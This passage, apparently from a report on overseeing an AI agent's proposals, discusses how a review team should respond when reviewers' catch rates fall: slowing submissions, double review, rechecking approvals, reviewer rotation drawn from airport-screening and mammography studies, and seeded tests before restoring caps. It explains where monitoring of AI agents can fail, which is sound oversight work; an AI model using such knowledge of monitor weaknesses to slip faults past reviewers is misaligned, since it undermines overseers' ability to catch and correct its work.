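The quickest response is to slow submissions. Halving the cap to 96 proposals a day would let two people review each one separately. If each catches 60% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. The real gain would be smaller because when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too, as Chen and Howe note. For irreversible actions, the team should stop submissions until it knows what went wrong. If an AI reviewer has failed after an update, the team can restore the previous version.

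Recent approvals also need another look. If reviewers caught only 60% of faults for a month, about 15 of the team's 38 real faults would get through, compared with 8 at the usual 80%. Rechecking all of the roughly 3,800 approvals would take the whole team about 16 days. A random sample of 240 would take one day but contain only about one of the 15 missed faults, so the team should start with approvals that can still be undone and where a fault would do the most damage. People other than the original reviewers should recheck them, without seeing the earlier comments.

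The evidence for rotating reviewers, a common suggestion, is mixed. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field study in which 22 screeners could continue for up to an hour while 19 kept to the usual limit. The groups caught 85.5% and 85.7% of the planted threats, respectively. Among those allowed to continue, the catch rate fell over time only when images arrived quickly. They could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study doesn't show that a compulsory hour would be safe.

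Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend that mammogram readers choose their own session lengths, because false alarms rose again after breaks. They also describe a Norwegian study in which experts found 5% fewer cancers over the first 100 cases. Long sessions may therefore do harm in some settings. For an overloaded team, the airport results favour reducing the load before shortening shifts.

These studies cover minutes and hours. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers over a longer period, so that no one handles too large a share of an agent's changes, but they didn't test it. A newcomer may question what a regular reviewer has come to accept, but will know the code less well. A team could use seeded tests to compare rotating reviewers with keeping the same ones, although it would need about 290 tests under each arrangement to detect a ten-point difference.

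At many European airports, a screener whose score falls below the minimum has to retrain and pass an image test before returning to work. A review team could likewise raise its cap in steps, testing again at each step. One good month isn't enough to restore the full cap, because catching 40 errors out of 50 is still compatible with a true catch rate of 67%.
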